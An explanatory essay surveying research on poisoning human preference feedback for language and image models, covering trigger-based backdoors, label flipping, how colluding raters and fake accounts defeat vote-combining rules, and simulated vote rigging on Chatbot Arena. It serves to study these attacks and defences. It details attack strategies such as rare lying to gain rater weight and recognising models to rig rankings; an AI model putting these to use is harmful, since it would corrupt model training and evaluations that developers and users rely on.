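Random guessing would score 50 per cent on these questions, so the 51 per cent result may mean that training removed the model's preference for the sensible answer without teaching it to prefer the invented one. The 65 per cent result is better evidence that the model learned the claim.

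The poisoned ratings made up a tenth of the training examples, but probably all of the examples about wags, since the animal does not exist. One determined person could easily submit two hundred ratings if the service sets no limit. The researchers also ran tests on real topics, using false financial news and computer code with a security check switched off.

The researchers also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback. They report that a few hundred poisoned examples had measurable effects and that the attack still worked when ordinary feedback outnumbered poisoned feedback by orders of magnitude. The exact proportions are uncertain. The later version of the paper gives a success rate of 73 per cent for one poisoned example per hundred ordinary ones, but this ratio conflicts with the 2025 text.

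That later version, which Hilel and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, adds tests in which the model writes its own answer. These are closer to normal use, and the attack did much worse in them. Even with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, only 16 per cent of the answers contained the invented facts or false news. The attack produced insecure code more often, 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers wrote poisoned examples directly into the training data, the model gave the invented facts in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. The training method could clearly teach the claims, so an ordinary user's main handicap seems to be having to introduce them indirectly, through a contrived request.

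The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation and concluded that the weakness does not depend on the training method. Their figures support this only weakly, because the success rate was 11 per cent on two-option questions and 5 per cent on open-ended ones.

Other limits make it hard to apply the results to a commercial chatbot. The main figures come from one seven-billion-parameter model, although the researchers cross-checked them on another of the same size, Qwen 2.5-7B. They tested only a handful of claims. They tried the random-choice request on GPT-5 and got a balanced mix of true and false statements, but did not train GPT-5 on the ratings. No real users took part, and the researchers acknowledge that companies may already filter this kind of feedback.

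### Supplying whole examples

A contributor who writes the prompt as well as the label can add a *trigger*, a word or feature that switches on a planted behaviour. Pathmanathan and colleagues added one to prompts in a set of 42,537 comparisons and flipped the labels on those prompts, so that the model would learn to prefer harmful answers when the trigger appeared. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, the results were:

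| Share of comparisons poisoned | Number | Chosen at random | Chosen for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Selecting examples well had about the same effect as using eight times as many. However, the researchers first had to train the model on the clean dataset to make the selection. The choices also did not transfer well between models. The most influential 0.5 per cent of examples for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22 per cent, and those for Llama 2 7B barely overlapped with either.

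A contributor who can also write the answers can make a model mention a chosen name or topic more often. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) rewrote preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and added a short everyday question to the prompts as a trigger. They poisoned 3 per cent of a dataset and used it to train 21 models. The trigger raised the rate of mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by less than one in Yi-1.5-9B. The effect could vary as much between targets in a single model. In Llama 2 7B, the trigger raised the rate for Trump by 96 points but for Tesla by only 4.

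Larger models were not reliably safer. The average increase was 67 points for Llama 2 7B and 12 for Llama 2 13B, but the larger Qwen 1.5 model was more vulnerable than the smaller one. The later version of *POISONBENCH*, which tested 22 models, likewise found that the effect of size differed between model families. Fu and colleagues also found that similar triggers they had not put in the training data could set off the behaviour.

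Pathmanathan and colleagues compared their 0.5 per cent with the 4 per cent or more that earlier attacks had needed against PPO, the reinforcement learning procedure that developers have commonly used with a reward model. They suspected that PPO is harder to poison because learning happens in two steps, first in the reward model and then in the language model. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar difference with newer models. Flipping the labels on 2 per cent of comparisons, all containing a trigger, made a model trained by direct preference optimisation comply with every harmful test request that included the trigger. Flipping 5 per cent had almost no effect on a model trained with a reward model and PPO.

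But a reward model does not reliably stop an attack. Wu and colleagues got past one by poisoning 1 per cent of labels, probably because getting a model to choose one particular answer is easier than getting it to comply with harmful requests of every kind. Sanderson and colleagues got past one by also poisoning supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns from example answers. They poisoned 90 examples, which was 2 per cent of the 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests and about 0.4 per cent of all 24,500 at that stage. Before preference tuning, the model complied with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

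Preference tuning on clean data reduced that figure to nearly zero. But when the researchers also flipped 5 per cent of the preference labels, the planted behaviour survived in the larger models, though not in the smallest. A developer who tested poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned preferences only separately would have concluded that both were harmless. To exploit this, the group would need people at both stages using the same trigger. In a test with less poison and two unrelated triggers, neither trigger had much effect after PPO.

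Work on image generators shows that a group may not need to control any labels. Duan and colleagues considered a contributor who submits pairs of pictures for other people to judge. One picture looks like a good response to the prompt, but small alterations make image-recognition software represent it as a different "target" concept. The other picture is visibly worse. Honest annotators should prefer the first, and the training system then learns to reward the target concept for prompts containing a chosen trigger.

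The attack reached success rates of up to 96.9 per cent in tests on two image generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It worked both through a reward model and direct preference optimisation. The contributor carrying out the attack must know which image-recognition component the developer uses, which is realistic only if that component is public. Where the attack works, a majority of sincere judgments gives no protection, because every judgment can be sincere and extra honest annotators would only confirm the preference the attacker wants.

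### What different goals cost, and what ordinary tests show

Lowering a model's quality on every subject is the hardest goal, because honest labels throughout the dataset counteract the group's. If the group targets one subject, it mainly has to overcome the honest examples about that subject, which may be few. A trigger phrase may not appear in any honest examples, in which case the group supplies every example that contains it, even if it contributes only 0.5 per cent of the dataset.

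A trigger phrase has no effect until someone uses it. A group that wants to get past a model's safety training can type the phrase itself. To affect other people, it has to pick words that they already use, and honest examples will often contain those words too. Wang and colleagues tried this by flipping labels only on existing questions that began with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2 per cent of such questions, but also to 54.4 per cent of other prompts, so the planted behaviour was not well confined to the trigger.

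Some attacks barely changed the model's results on ordinary tests:

| Experiment | Intended change | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A higher or lower score for one answer | Little loss of accuracy on other comparisons |
| Hilel and colleagues, with full data access | Invented facts | General knowledge score fell from 63.2% to 62.9% |
| Fu and colleagues | More mentions of a name after a trigger | Without the trigger, mentions changed by less than 3 points on average in most models |
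| Wang and colleagues, with a trigger | Longer answers to "How" questions | Harmful answers to other prompts rose from 8.5% to 14.3% |

The tests measure different things, so an unchanged score on one doesn't rule out serious damage. When Wang and colleagues flipped labels at random, their reward model still picked the safer of two answers 69.9 per cent of the time, the same as before, but the language model trained with it gave nearly twice as many harmful answers.

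## How the rule for combining judgments sets a group's power

When several people judge the same item, a group's power depends on its share of those judgments and on how the developer combines them. Ten colluding raters in a hundred can decide a close majority vote, but their ratings may shift an average only slightly and leave a median unchanged.

### The honest-majority argument

An *honest majority* is the condition that more than half of the judgments that count are sincere. Many defences rest on it. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, point out that three earlier methods for coping with hostile annotators all assume that most annotators are honest. The argument for relying on this condition has four premises:

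1. Most judgments are sincere.
2. Sincere people are usually right.
3. Their errors are independent.
4. All of this holds on every item.

An insincere minority can make the majority of a large panel wrong, because honest contributors' mistakes add to the minority's votes. So it doesn't follow from the premises that the majority will be right whatever the minority does.

Suppose that on a panel of five, honest raters are right 80 per cent of the time and colluders always vote for the wrong answer.

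| Colluders among five raters | Honest raters who must be right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 94% |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 51% |
| 3 | impossible | 0% |

In a large panel luck matters less, and there is a fairly sharp threshold. Let $c$ be the group's share of the judgments on an item and $p$ the accuracy of honest contributors. The right answer gets a fraction $(1-c)p$ of the votes and loses when that is below one half:

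$$(1-c)\,p < \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

If honest contributors are right with probability $p = 0.8$, the group needs 37.5 per cent of the judgments. At $p = 0.6$ it needs only 17 per cent, and it needs half only if honest contributors never make a mistake.

Adding raters makes the result more accurate if the share of colluding raters is below the threshold, and less accurate if it is above. If 20 per cent of raters collude and honest raters are right 80 per cent of the time, increasing the number of raters from five to 100 raises the chance of a correct result from 82 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. If 40 per cent collude, the same increase lowers the chance from 51 per cent to 21 per cent, and with 1,000 raters it is about 2 per cent.

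### Objections to the premises

A developer can rarely check that most judgments are sincere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that how a platform hires them affects who they are. Inattentive labellers unintentionally lower the share of judgments a colluding group needs. If a quarter of the non-colluders click at random and the rest are right 80 per cent of the time, their combined accuracy is 72.5 per cent, and the group needs 31 per cent of the judgments instead of 37.5. Most judgments must also be sincere on each individual item, and a service with mostly honest users can still have items that few of them rate.

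The claim that sincere people are usually right applies only where there is a right answer. For matters of taste, $p$ becomes the fraction of honest contributors on the more popular side. If 55 per cent of them prefer one answer to another, a group that supplies just over 9 per cent of all judgments can reverse the result. A small group can therefore change the outcome of a close question, though less may be at stake when honest opinion is nearly even.

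Judgments are not independent when contributors share a source. Paying for accuracy does not necessarily prevent this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites earlier research showing that such payments can become prohibitively expensive as AI improves, because workers can simply accept its near-perfect suggestions. Suppose half of the honest raters copy a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the other half judge for themselves with the same accuracy. When the chatbot is right, 90 per cent of honest raters are right, and a colluding group would need 44 per cent of the judgments to win. When the chatbot is wrong, only 40 per cent of honest raters are right, so the majority is wrong even without colluders. A developer who measured only individual accuracy would not detect this, because each person is still right 80 per cent of the time.

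An average over items can mislead in the same way. An average accuracy of 80 per cent might combine 95 per cent on an easy half of the items with 65 per cent on a hard half. The group would then need 47 per cent of the judgments on an easy item but only 23 per cent on a hard one. Resistance should be judged by the lower figure, because the group can choose its targets.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

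With a rating scale, the developer can average the ratings instead of counting votes. If honest contributors give an answer a mean rating of 3 out of 5, and a group with 5 per cent of the ratings gives it a 5, the new mean is $0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 5 = 3.1$. In general, a group with share $c$ of the ratings that rates the answer $v$ moves an honest mean of $m$ by $c(v-m)$. The ends of the scale therefore limit how far the group can move the mean. If the software mistakenly accepted ratings of 100, the same group could raise the mean by 4.85.

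A shift of 0.1 in a mean rating may be harmless in a report on customer satisfaction, but it is enough to reverse the ranking of two answers whose means are 0.05 apart. A developer who trains on the higher-rated answer in each pair would then train on the wrong one.

The median is the middle rating when all ratings are in order. If ten raters in a hundred vote as high as possible, the fifty lowest ratings all come from the ninety honest raters. The median can therefore rise no higher than the 55.6th percentile of honest ratings ($50/90$). A group with 30 per cent of all ratings can push it to the 71st percentile, and one with 40 per cent to the 83rd. However extreme the group's votes are, the median stays within the range of honest ratings until the group has half of all ratings.

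The median also removes the reward for exaggerating. If nine people rate an answer 9 out of 10 and a tenth thinks it deserves a 6, the tenth can lower the mean from 8.7 to 8.2 by voting 1 instead, but the median is 9 with either vote.

The protection the median gives depends on how honest ratings are distributed. If most honest raters choose 3, the 55.6th percentile is still 3 and the group of ten does not change the median. But if 51 per cent of honest raters choose 1 and 49 per cent choose 5, ten colluders who vote 5 move the median from 1 to 5 while raising the mean by only 0.2. On a sharply divided question, the median behaves like a majority vote and can do worse than the mean.

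A *truncated mean* discards some of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, worked out when this is the best available rule. In their main model, experts answer yes or no, and the developer wants a probability that the answer is yes. Honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way. The adversaries know the truth, see the honest reports and plan together. If ten of a hundred experts are adversaries, the rule removes ten yes reports and ten no reports. If sixty of the hundred reports were yes, fifty of the remaining eighty would be yes, so the rule would give a probability of $50/80$, or 62.5 per cent.

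They judged rules by *regret*, the extra error compared with an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how the experts' errors are related. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand and experts are equally accurate on both, the worst-case regret of the truncated mean is

$$\frac{(1-c)(1-p)}{1-2c}$$

At $p = 0.8$ this is 0.20 with no adversaries, 0.225 when they make up 10 per cent and 0.35 when they make up 30 per cent. It reaches 0.5, no better than a coin toss, when they make up 37.5 per cent, the same threshold as for the majority vote. Above that share, the best rule does not use the experts' judgments.

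The number of experts does not appear in the formula. If honest experts' errors might be related in the worst possible way, the experts together are no more useful than one of them alone, so enlarging the panel without lowering the adversaries' share gains nothing. That assumption is pessimistic, and Guo and Kong's test was less severe. They combined a hundred image classifiers with adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. A randomised form of the truncated mean and a plain majority vote were both right about 96 per cent of the time. The truncated mean needs an estimate of the number of adversaries, which a developer may not have.

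### Giving reliable contributors more weight

All these rules treat contributors alike, which wastes information if some are much better than others. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating people's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. It usually starts by labelling every item by majority vote. It then compares each person's answers with these labels to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake, and recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable people. It repeats these two steps until the labels stop changing.

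In the simplest case there are two possible labels and each person has a single accuracy $q$. Their vote then has the weight

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A person who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, slightly more than the combined weight of five people who are right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who is right 15 per cent of the time gets −1.73, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer, which makes open, habitual lying a poor strategy.

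Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated such open liars in a pool of 40 ordinary workers who were right about 60 per cent of the time, five experts, and up to 40 adversaries who were right about 15 per cent of the time. One rule weighted each worker by how often they had agreed with the consensus, and these weights could never be negative. It did worse than a plain majority vote once adversaries made up about 30 per cent of the pool. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35 per cent, perhaps partly because they could consult the experts when unsure. However, the adversaries made their errors independently rather than colluding.

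A coordinated group can do better by telling the truth most of the time. Suppose 70 honest contributors are right 80 per cent of the time and 30 colluders lie on one item in ten. On a target item, an average of 56 people vote for the right answer and 44 for the wrong one, so a plain majority vote will usually be right. The colluders disagree with the consensus only on their targets, so they appear to be 90 per cent accurate and get a weight of 2.20 each, while honest contributors get 1.39. With these weights, the right answer totals about 78 and the wrong one about 85, so the group wins. In the next round its members appear to have made no errors, and their weight rises again.

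The less often the group lies, the fewer members it needs:

| Rule and behaviour of the group | Weight of each colluder | Share of judgments needed to flip a target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | same as everyone else's | 37.5% |
| Weighted vote, lies on 1 item in 10 | 2.20 | 27.5% |
| Weighted vote, lies on 1 item in 100 | 4.60 | 15.3% |

These figures apply to a large panel and a group that knows the right answers on other items. They show why a good record is weak evidence that someone will judge the next item honestly.

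Traganitis and Giannakis tested a cruder version of this strategy. They simulated 60 annotators, who each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items with one of three possible labels. The colluders gave the true label on half of the items and agreed on a wrong label for the other half. As the number of colluders grew, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method fell quickly to about 50 per cent, the level expected if it got every targeted item wrong and every other item right. The accuracy of the majority vote fell more slowly. In a second test, the colluders made ordinary-looking mistakes on the items they were not attacking. Dawid and Skene's method then stayed accurate until colluders made up about 20 per cent of annotators, after which it was the least accurate of the methods compared.

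The method fails because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, but colluders agree because they coordinate. To look for colluders, Traganitis and Giannakis relied on the fact that honest annotators who err independently agree with one another at rates that follow a simple mathematical pattern. They sorted annotators into those who fitted the pattern and those who did not. To tell which group was honest, they needed either an honest majority or one annotator whom the developer already trusted. Their method stayed accurate in most tests. But it put everyone in the same group and found no adversaries when colluders imitated honest mistakes and lied on only a few items, which is the behaviour that earns the most weight in the table above.

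Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, added false workers to four real datasets until they supplied half of all labels. Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD, a related method that also estimates how hard each item is, remained accurate when the false workers answered at random. But both methods and the majority vote became much less accurate on every dataset when the false workers all gave the same randomly chosen label.

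The colluders supplied half of the labels but were far fewer than half of the workers. In one dataset, 164 honest workers had supplied ten labels for each of 800 items. Ten colluders who each labelled every item would supply as many labels while making up 6 per cent of the workforce. Ueda and colleagues reduced the power of these busy colluders by giving less weight to labels from people who were likely to answer a given item. In their simulations, the same correction made results worse when the busiest workers were also the most accurate. A group could probably avoid the penalty by having more members who each do a normal amount of work.

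### Preference tuning as a combining rule

When most answers have only one judgment each, a group's power depends on how training combines those judgments. Suppose 52 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. If training makes the model's probabilities match people's choices, the model gives A 52 per cent of the time, and four people who change sides lower that to 48. If the developer instead maximises reward without limit, the model always gives A, and the same four people make it always give B. The penalty for drifting from the original model, $\beta$ in the training formulas, keeps real systems between these extremes.

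*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooling everyone's comparisons has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking one of a question's labellers at random each time and following that person's choice. A group's influence on a question therefore depends on its share of that question's labels. A group with 10 per cent of all labels but 80 per cent of those on one question would have 10 per cent of the influence overall but 80 per cent on that question. The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of fixed features and that users ask the same mix of questions as appeared in training. Neither assumption holds exactly for a large language model.

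When RLHF has no drift penalty to limit its pursuit of reward, a group can exploit answers that nobody wants. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that standard RLHF then picks the same winner as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by counting the rivals each person ranks below it and adding up those counts.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people compare every pair of ten possible answers, and an answer gets one point for each comparison it wins. Of these people, 89 rank A first and B second, and 11 rank B first and A second, so A scores 889 and B scores 811. If the 11 instead claim that A is worse than all nine other answers, A drops to 801 and B wins, although 89 people still say that A is better than B. This takes 88 false comparisons out of 4,500, or 2 per cent. With $M$ answers, the same tactic works for any group larger than $1/M$ of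 the contributors, provided that everyone else agrees on the runner-up. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so A's losses to bad answers also count against it when it is compared with B.

### Rules that make honesty the best policy

One way to stop such tricks is to remove the incentive. A combining rule is *strategyproof* if no contributor can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether RLHF can have this property. The paper assumes that each contributor has weights for how much they value each feature of an answer, knows how training works, and chooses labels to get the final model they want.

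A small example shows why a labeller might misstate her preferences. Anna values only brevity and Ben values only politeness. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no politeness. The developer learns a reward function for each person, adds the two together and picks the answer with the higher total. If both label truthfully, A wins by 1 to 0.75, and Anna gets half a unit of brevity. If Anna labels as though she disliked politeness as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins with 0.75 and she gets three quarters of a unit.

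In the worst case, one dishonest contributor can make the model almost worthless to everybody. Suppose ten people each value accuracy at 0.1, for a total of 1. An eleventh slightly prefers a useless answer that happens to be full of emojis. Nobody cares about emojis, but the eleventh person falsely claims to value them as strongly as the system allows. If that maximum is 1, the useless answer can win. Contributors cannot state such strengths directly, but in the usual statistical model a person who always chooses the same way appears to care more than one who sometimes wavers. This example depends on ten people who care only mildly and on a method that treats the apparent strength of each person's preferences as real. It proves that a good result is not guaranteed, but does not estimate what usually happens.

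Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ contributors, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the welfare that the best model would provide. They derived this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. According to that theorem, a voting rule that can produce at least three different winners and never rewards misreporting must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Under a later version of the theorem, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that can choose only between two fixed options.

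Suppose ten contributors each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and all share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Every other answer is worth nothing to them. The second choice would give the group a total value of 9.9, but any dictator, fixed or random, would pick a personal favourite, which gives the group only 1. A rule designed to select good compromises would choose the second choice, but then each contributor could gain by pretending to dislike it.

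Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof in their model if contributors always choose the answer they prefer. They also proved that the random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. Real preferences may cause less trouble than that, since the rule lost only a limited fraction of the possible welfare on four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and whom a self-driving car should spare.

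Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the median. Their method estimates each contributor's weights from their comparisons, takes the median weight for each feature, allows for uncertainty by assuming the least favourable values, and trains the model that does best under those values. They assume that the model can adjust each feature independently, so that it could be brief and rude or brief and polite, for example. The best model then has as much or as little of each feature as possible, depending only on the sign of the median, so contributors gain nothing by exaggerating.

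If the developer knew everybody's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. In practice, the developer must estimate them from $n$ comparisons per person, which lets a dishonest contributor gain an advantage. That advantage shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. The model also approaches the best one as contributors and comparisons increase, provided that contributors' tastes are a fair sample of the population's and the developer can tell whose labels are whose. The method wouldn't work with thumbs ratings if the company has removed users' identities from them. Most developers also can't adjust features independently, since a more detailed answer, for instance, is usually longer.

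### Why protection against individuals does not stop groups

Under a strategyproof rule, no one can gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same, but two people who misreport together may both gain. For example, a hotel owner, a restaurant owner and a customer might train a travel chatbot by voting on each business separately, with the majority deciding whether the chatbot promotes it. Each owner gains 2 if the chatbot promotes their own business and loses 1 if it promotes the other's. The customer loses 2 from each promotion.

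| Votes | What the chatbot promotes | Hotel owner | Restaurant owner | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is truthful | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the hotel owner lies, by supporting the restaurant | restaurant | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Both owners support both businesses | both | 1 | 1 | −4 |

The rule is strategyproof because neither owner can gain by lying alone, but together they can trade votes and leave the customer worse off. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median rule allows the same trade, because it also decides each feature separately by the sign of the middle vote. One person with two accounts could make the trade alone.

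Payment schemes can have the same gap. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a platform that updates each worker's weight after every round. The paper's definition of truthfulness requires that each worker gain more long-term influence or payment by being honest, which is again a condition on one worker at a time.

A more basic limit of strategyproof rules is that they encourage people to report what they really want, which may be harmful. Someone whose income depends on a chatbot recommending a product can truthfully report a preference for answers that recommend it. If enough contributors do this, they will get the answers they want without misreporting their preferences.

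Kim and colleagues therefore tried to limit what a group can achieve rather than ensure that its members are honest. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer and ask how often the model could give that answer if the group used its most effective voting strategy. Standard RLHF cannot guarantee a limit below 100 per cent for a minority. Neither can Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a model whose answers no rival model's answers can beat on average.

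Their own rule scores each answer by its worst result against any single rival, and the model gives answers in proportion to these scores. In the example with ten answers, A scores 89 per cent and B scores 11 per cent, both from their comparison with each other, and the other answers score zero. If the 11 people pretend that A is the worst answer, the scores don't change, so the model still gives B 11 per cent of the time, exactly the group's share.

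The guarantee is much looser than that example. A group with a share $w$ of the population can never raise its answer's probability above $(1+w)/2$, which is 55 per cent for a group of one tenth. The results were better than the guarantee in a simulation with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A group that manipulated its votes raised its film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under one version of the new rule. However, people preferred the most proportional version's choices to a random film only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for standard RLHF.

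Proportional rules suit questions of taste, where a minority arguably should get its answer some of the time, but they are a poor fit for questions of fact. If 11 per cent of raters support a false dose for a drug, a model that follows a proportional rule will give that dose to about one in nine users who ask.

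## Participation, fake accounts and a group's share of the judgments

Whichever combining rule a developer uses, only the people who submit judgments count. A service with millions of honest users gets no protection from those who never rate anything. Let $H$ be the number of honest users who meet an item or subject, $r$ the fraction of them who rate it, and $g$ the size of the group. If every member of the group rates it and nobody rates twice, the group's share of the ratings is

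$$\frac{g}{g + rH}$$

Suppose a service has a million honest users, 1 per cent of whom leave ratings, and a group of 500 manipulators who all leave ratings. The group makes up 0.05 per cent of the users but supplies 4.8 per cent of the ratings, because only 10,000 honest users leave any. Suppose also that only 10,000 honest users ask about a particular subject, such as a small town's mayoral election. At the same response rate, they leave 100 ratings. If all 500 manipulators rate answers about the election, they supply 83 per cent of the ratings on that subject.

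If honest raters are right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote goes wrong once a group has 37.5 per cent of the judgments, or six for every ten honest ones. To keep a group of 500 below that share, about 833 honest raters need to respond, which is 8.3 per cent of the 10,000 people who ask about the election.

The threshold is only a rough guide for a chatbot, because two users rarely rate the same answer. A group's share of the labels on a question still matters in preference tuning, however.

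### How often people rate answers

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how often Google's developers clicked thumbs up or down in their coding assistant. They sampled 372 regular users, who had about 6,300 conversations in nine weeks. These users rated about 200 of the assistant's 36,000 answers, or 0.6 per cent, and left a rating in 2 per cent of conversations. The researchers attributed the low rate to people's reluctance to interrupt their work.

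People give feedback far more often when they have agreed to take part in a trial. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports that 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times in 111 conversations, a rate of 86.5 per cent. The table applies these rates to the 10,000 people who ask about the election, assuming one conversation each.

| Honest response rate | Honest ratings | Share held by a group of 500 | Group size that reaches 37.5% |
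|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (coding assistant, per answer) | 60 | 89% | 36 |
| 1% (assumed above) | 100 | 83% | 60 |
| 2% (coding assistant, per conversation) | 200 | 71% | 120 |
| 8.3% (needed against 500) | 833 | 37.5% | 500 |
| 86.5% (genomics trial) | 8,650 | 5% | 5,190 |

Professional programmers may rate more or less often than the general public, so the 2 per cent figure is only a guide. It would have to be wrong by a factor of four to keep the group of 500 below the threshold.

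Members of a group can also rate more than once. The 372 developers averaged about half a rating each over nine weeks, so one account that left a rating every day would have contributed as many as about 117 of them. A few very active raters can also supply a large share of the ratings without any deception, as they do on X.

A developer could collect more feedback from honest users by inferring it from their messages. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for satisfaction or annoyance in users' messages and found one or the other in about 8 per cent of them. That is close to the rate needed in the election example, but the signal is less reliable than a click. The model's labels matched the researchers' own in 75 per cent of the cases they checked.

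Written feedback is also mostly negative. About 7 per cent of the developers' messages were negative and 1 per cent positive. In a different set of conversations, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in 1.25 per cent of messages, because satisfied users often just leave. A group that praises an answer may therefore have little honest praise to compete with. Annoyed users eventually stop giving feedback too. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) gave up correcting a chatbot if it got basic things wrong more than twice.

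### Why a majority of people may not be a majority of accounts

*Fake accounts*, which researchers call Sybil accounts, are accounts that one party controls but the developer counts as separate people. When they are present, $g$ in the formula is a number of accounts, and the group of 500 in the election example could be one person. Of the 101 people leaving ratings, 100 would then be honest, but they would hold only 17 per cent of the accounts, so the honest-majority condition would fail for judgments even though it held for people.

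The computer scientist John Douceur described this attack in 2002 and showed that one party can practically always pose as many users unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Most services settle for making each extra account harder to obtain.

Requiring a login is the usual first step. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, consider it the most effective way to raise the price of an account. An attacker needs a new e-mail address, phone number or social media profile for each account, while an honest user usually has one already. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous.

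Limiting how much each account can do forces an attacker to get more accounts. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' habits, for example by setting it at their median number of requests. That limit would restrict almost half of the honest users, including the most active, so a developer who wants their ratings would have to set it higher.

A developer can also ignore ratings from new accounts until those accounts have a history of normal use. This delays an attacker, who can still prepare accounts in advance or buy old ones. It also excludes newcomers, who may be the people most interested in a new subject.

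The strictest option is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an identity document or a scan of the face or iris. This makes it hard for one person to pose as 500, but 500 recruited people can still take part. Many honest users won't hand over such data to give a thumbs-up, and some have no suitable document.

Any of these checks can raise the group's share of the judgments by driving away honest raters. A check lowers the share only if it removes a larger fraction of the group's accounts than of the honest raters. Suppose a login requirement halves the 500 fake accounts but deters 60 of the 100 honest people who would have rated answers about the election. The group's share rises from 83 to 86 per cent. If the requirement removed 90 per cent of the fake accounts and deterred the same 60 people, the share would fall to 56 per cent.

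### Two simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence on the price of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. In January 2025, two research teams published estimates of what it would take to rig its ranking. Both teams used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate attacks, without changing the live site's ranking.

A voter who wants to help a particular model must recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues found that asking "Who are you?" revealed the maker or model family more than 90 per cent of the time, but the site discards votes when an answer contains a model's name. So they collected 50 answers per model to each of 200 prompts in several categories and trained a simple program on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, the program could tell most target models from the others with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

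In their simulation, the attacker voted only after recognising the target. The table gives some of the results.

| Target and change in rank | Votes the target already had | Attacker's votes | Attacker's share of the target's votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 0.7% | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 3.4% | 45,000 |
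| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 3.9% | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 6.2% | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 13.5% | 24,000 |

The 3,127 votes that took Claude to first place were 6 per cent of the votes on Claude but only 0.2 per cent of all votes on the site. Because few people had judged the lowest-ranked model, it needed far fewer votes to climb four places, though these were a larger share of the votes on it.

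Huang and colleagues write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their figures for the top five models range from 163 to 3,125. The number of prompts is a better measure of the attacker's work, because with 129 models on the site, a given model appears in only about one battle in 65. The attacker therefore has to submit tens of thousands of prompts to cast a few hundred useful votes.

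*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting in battles that don't include it. The site calculates all the models' scores together, using the same formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for model C in a battle between B and C lowers B's score and may let A overtake B.

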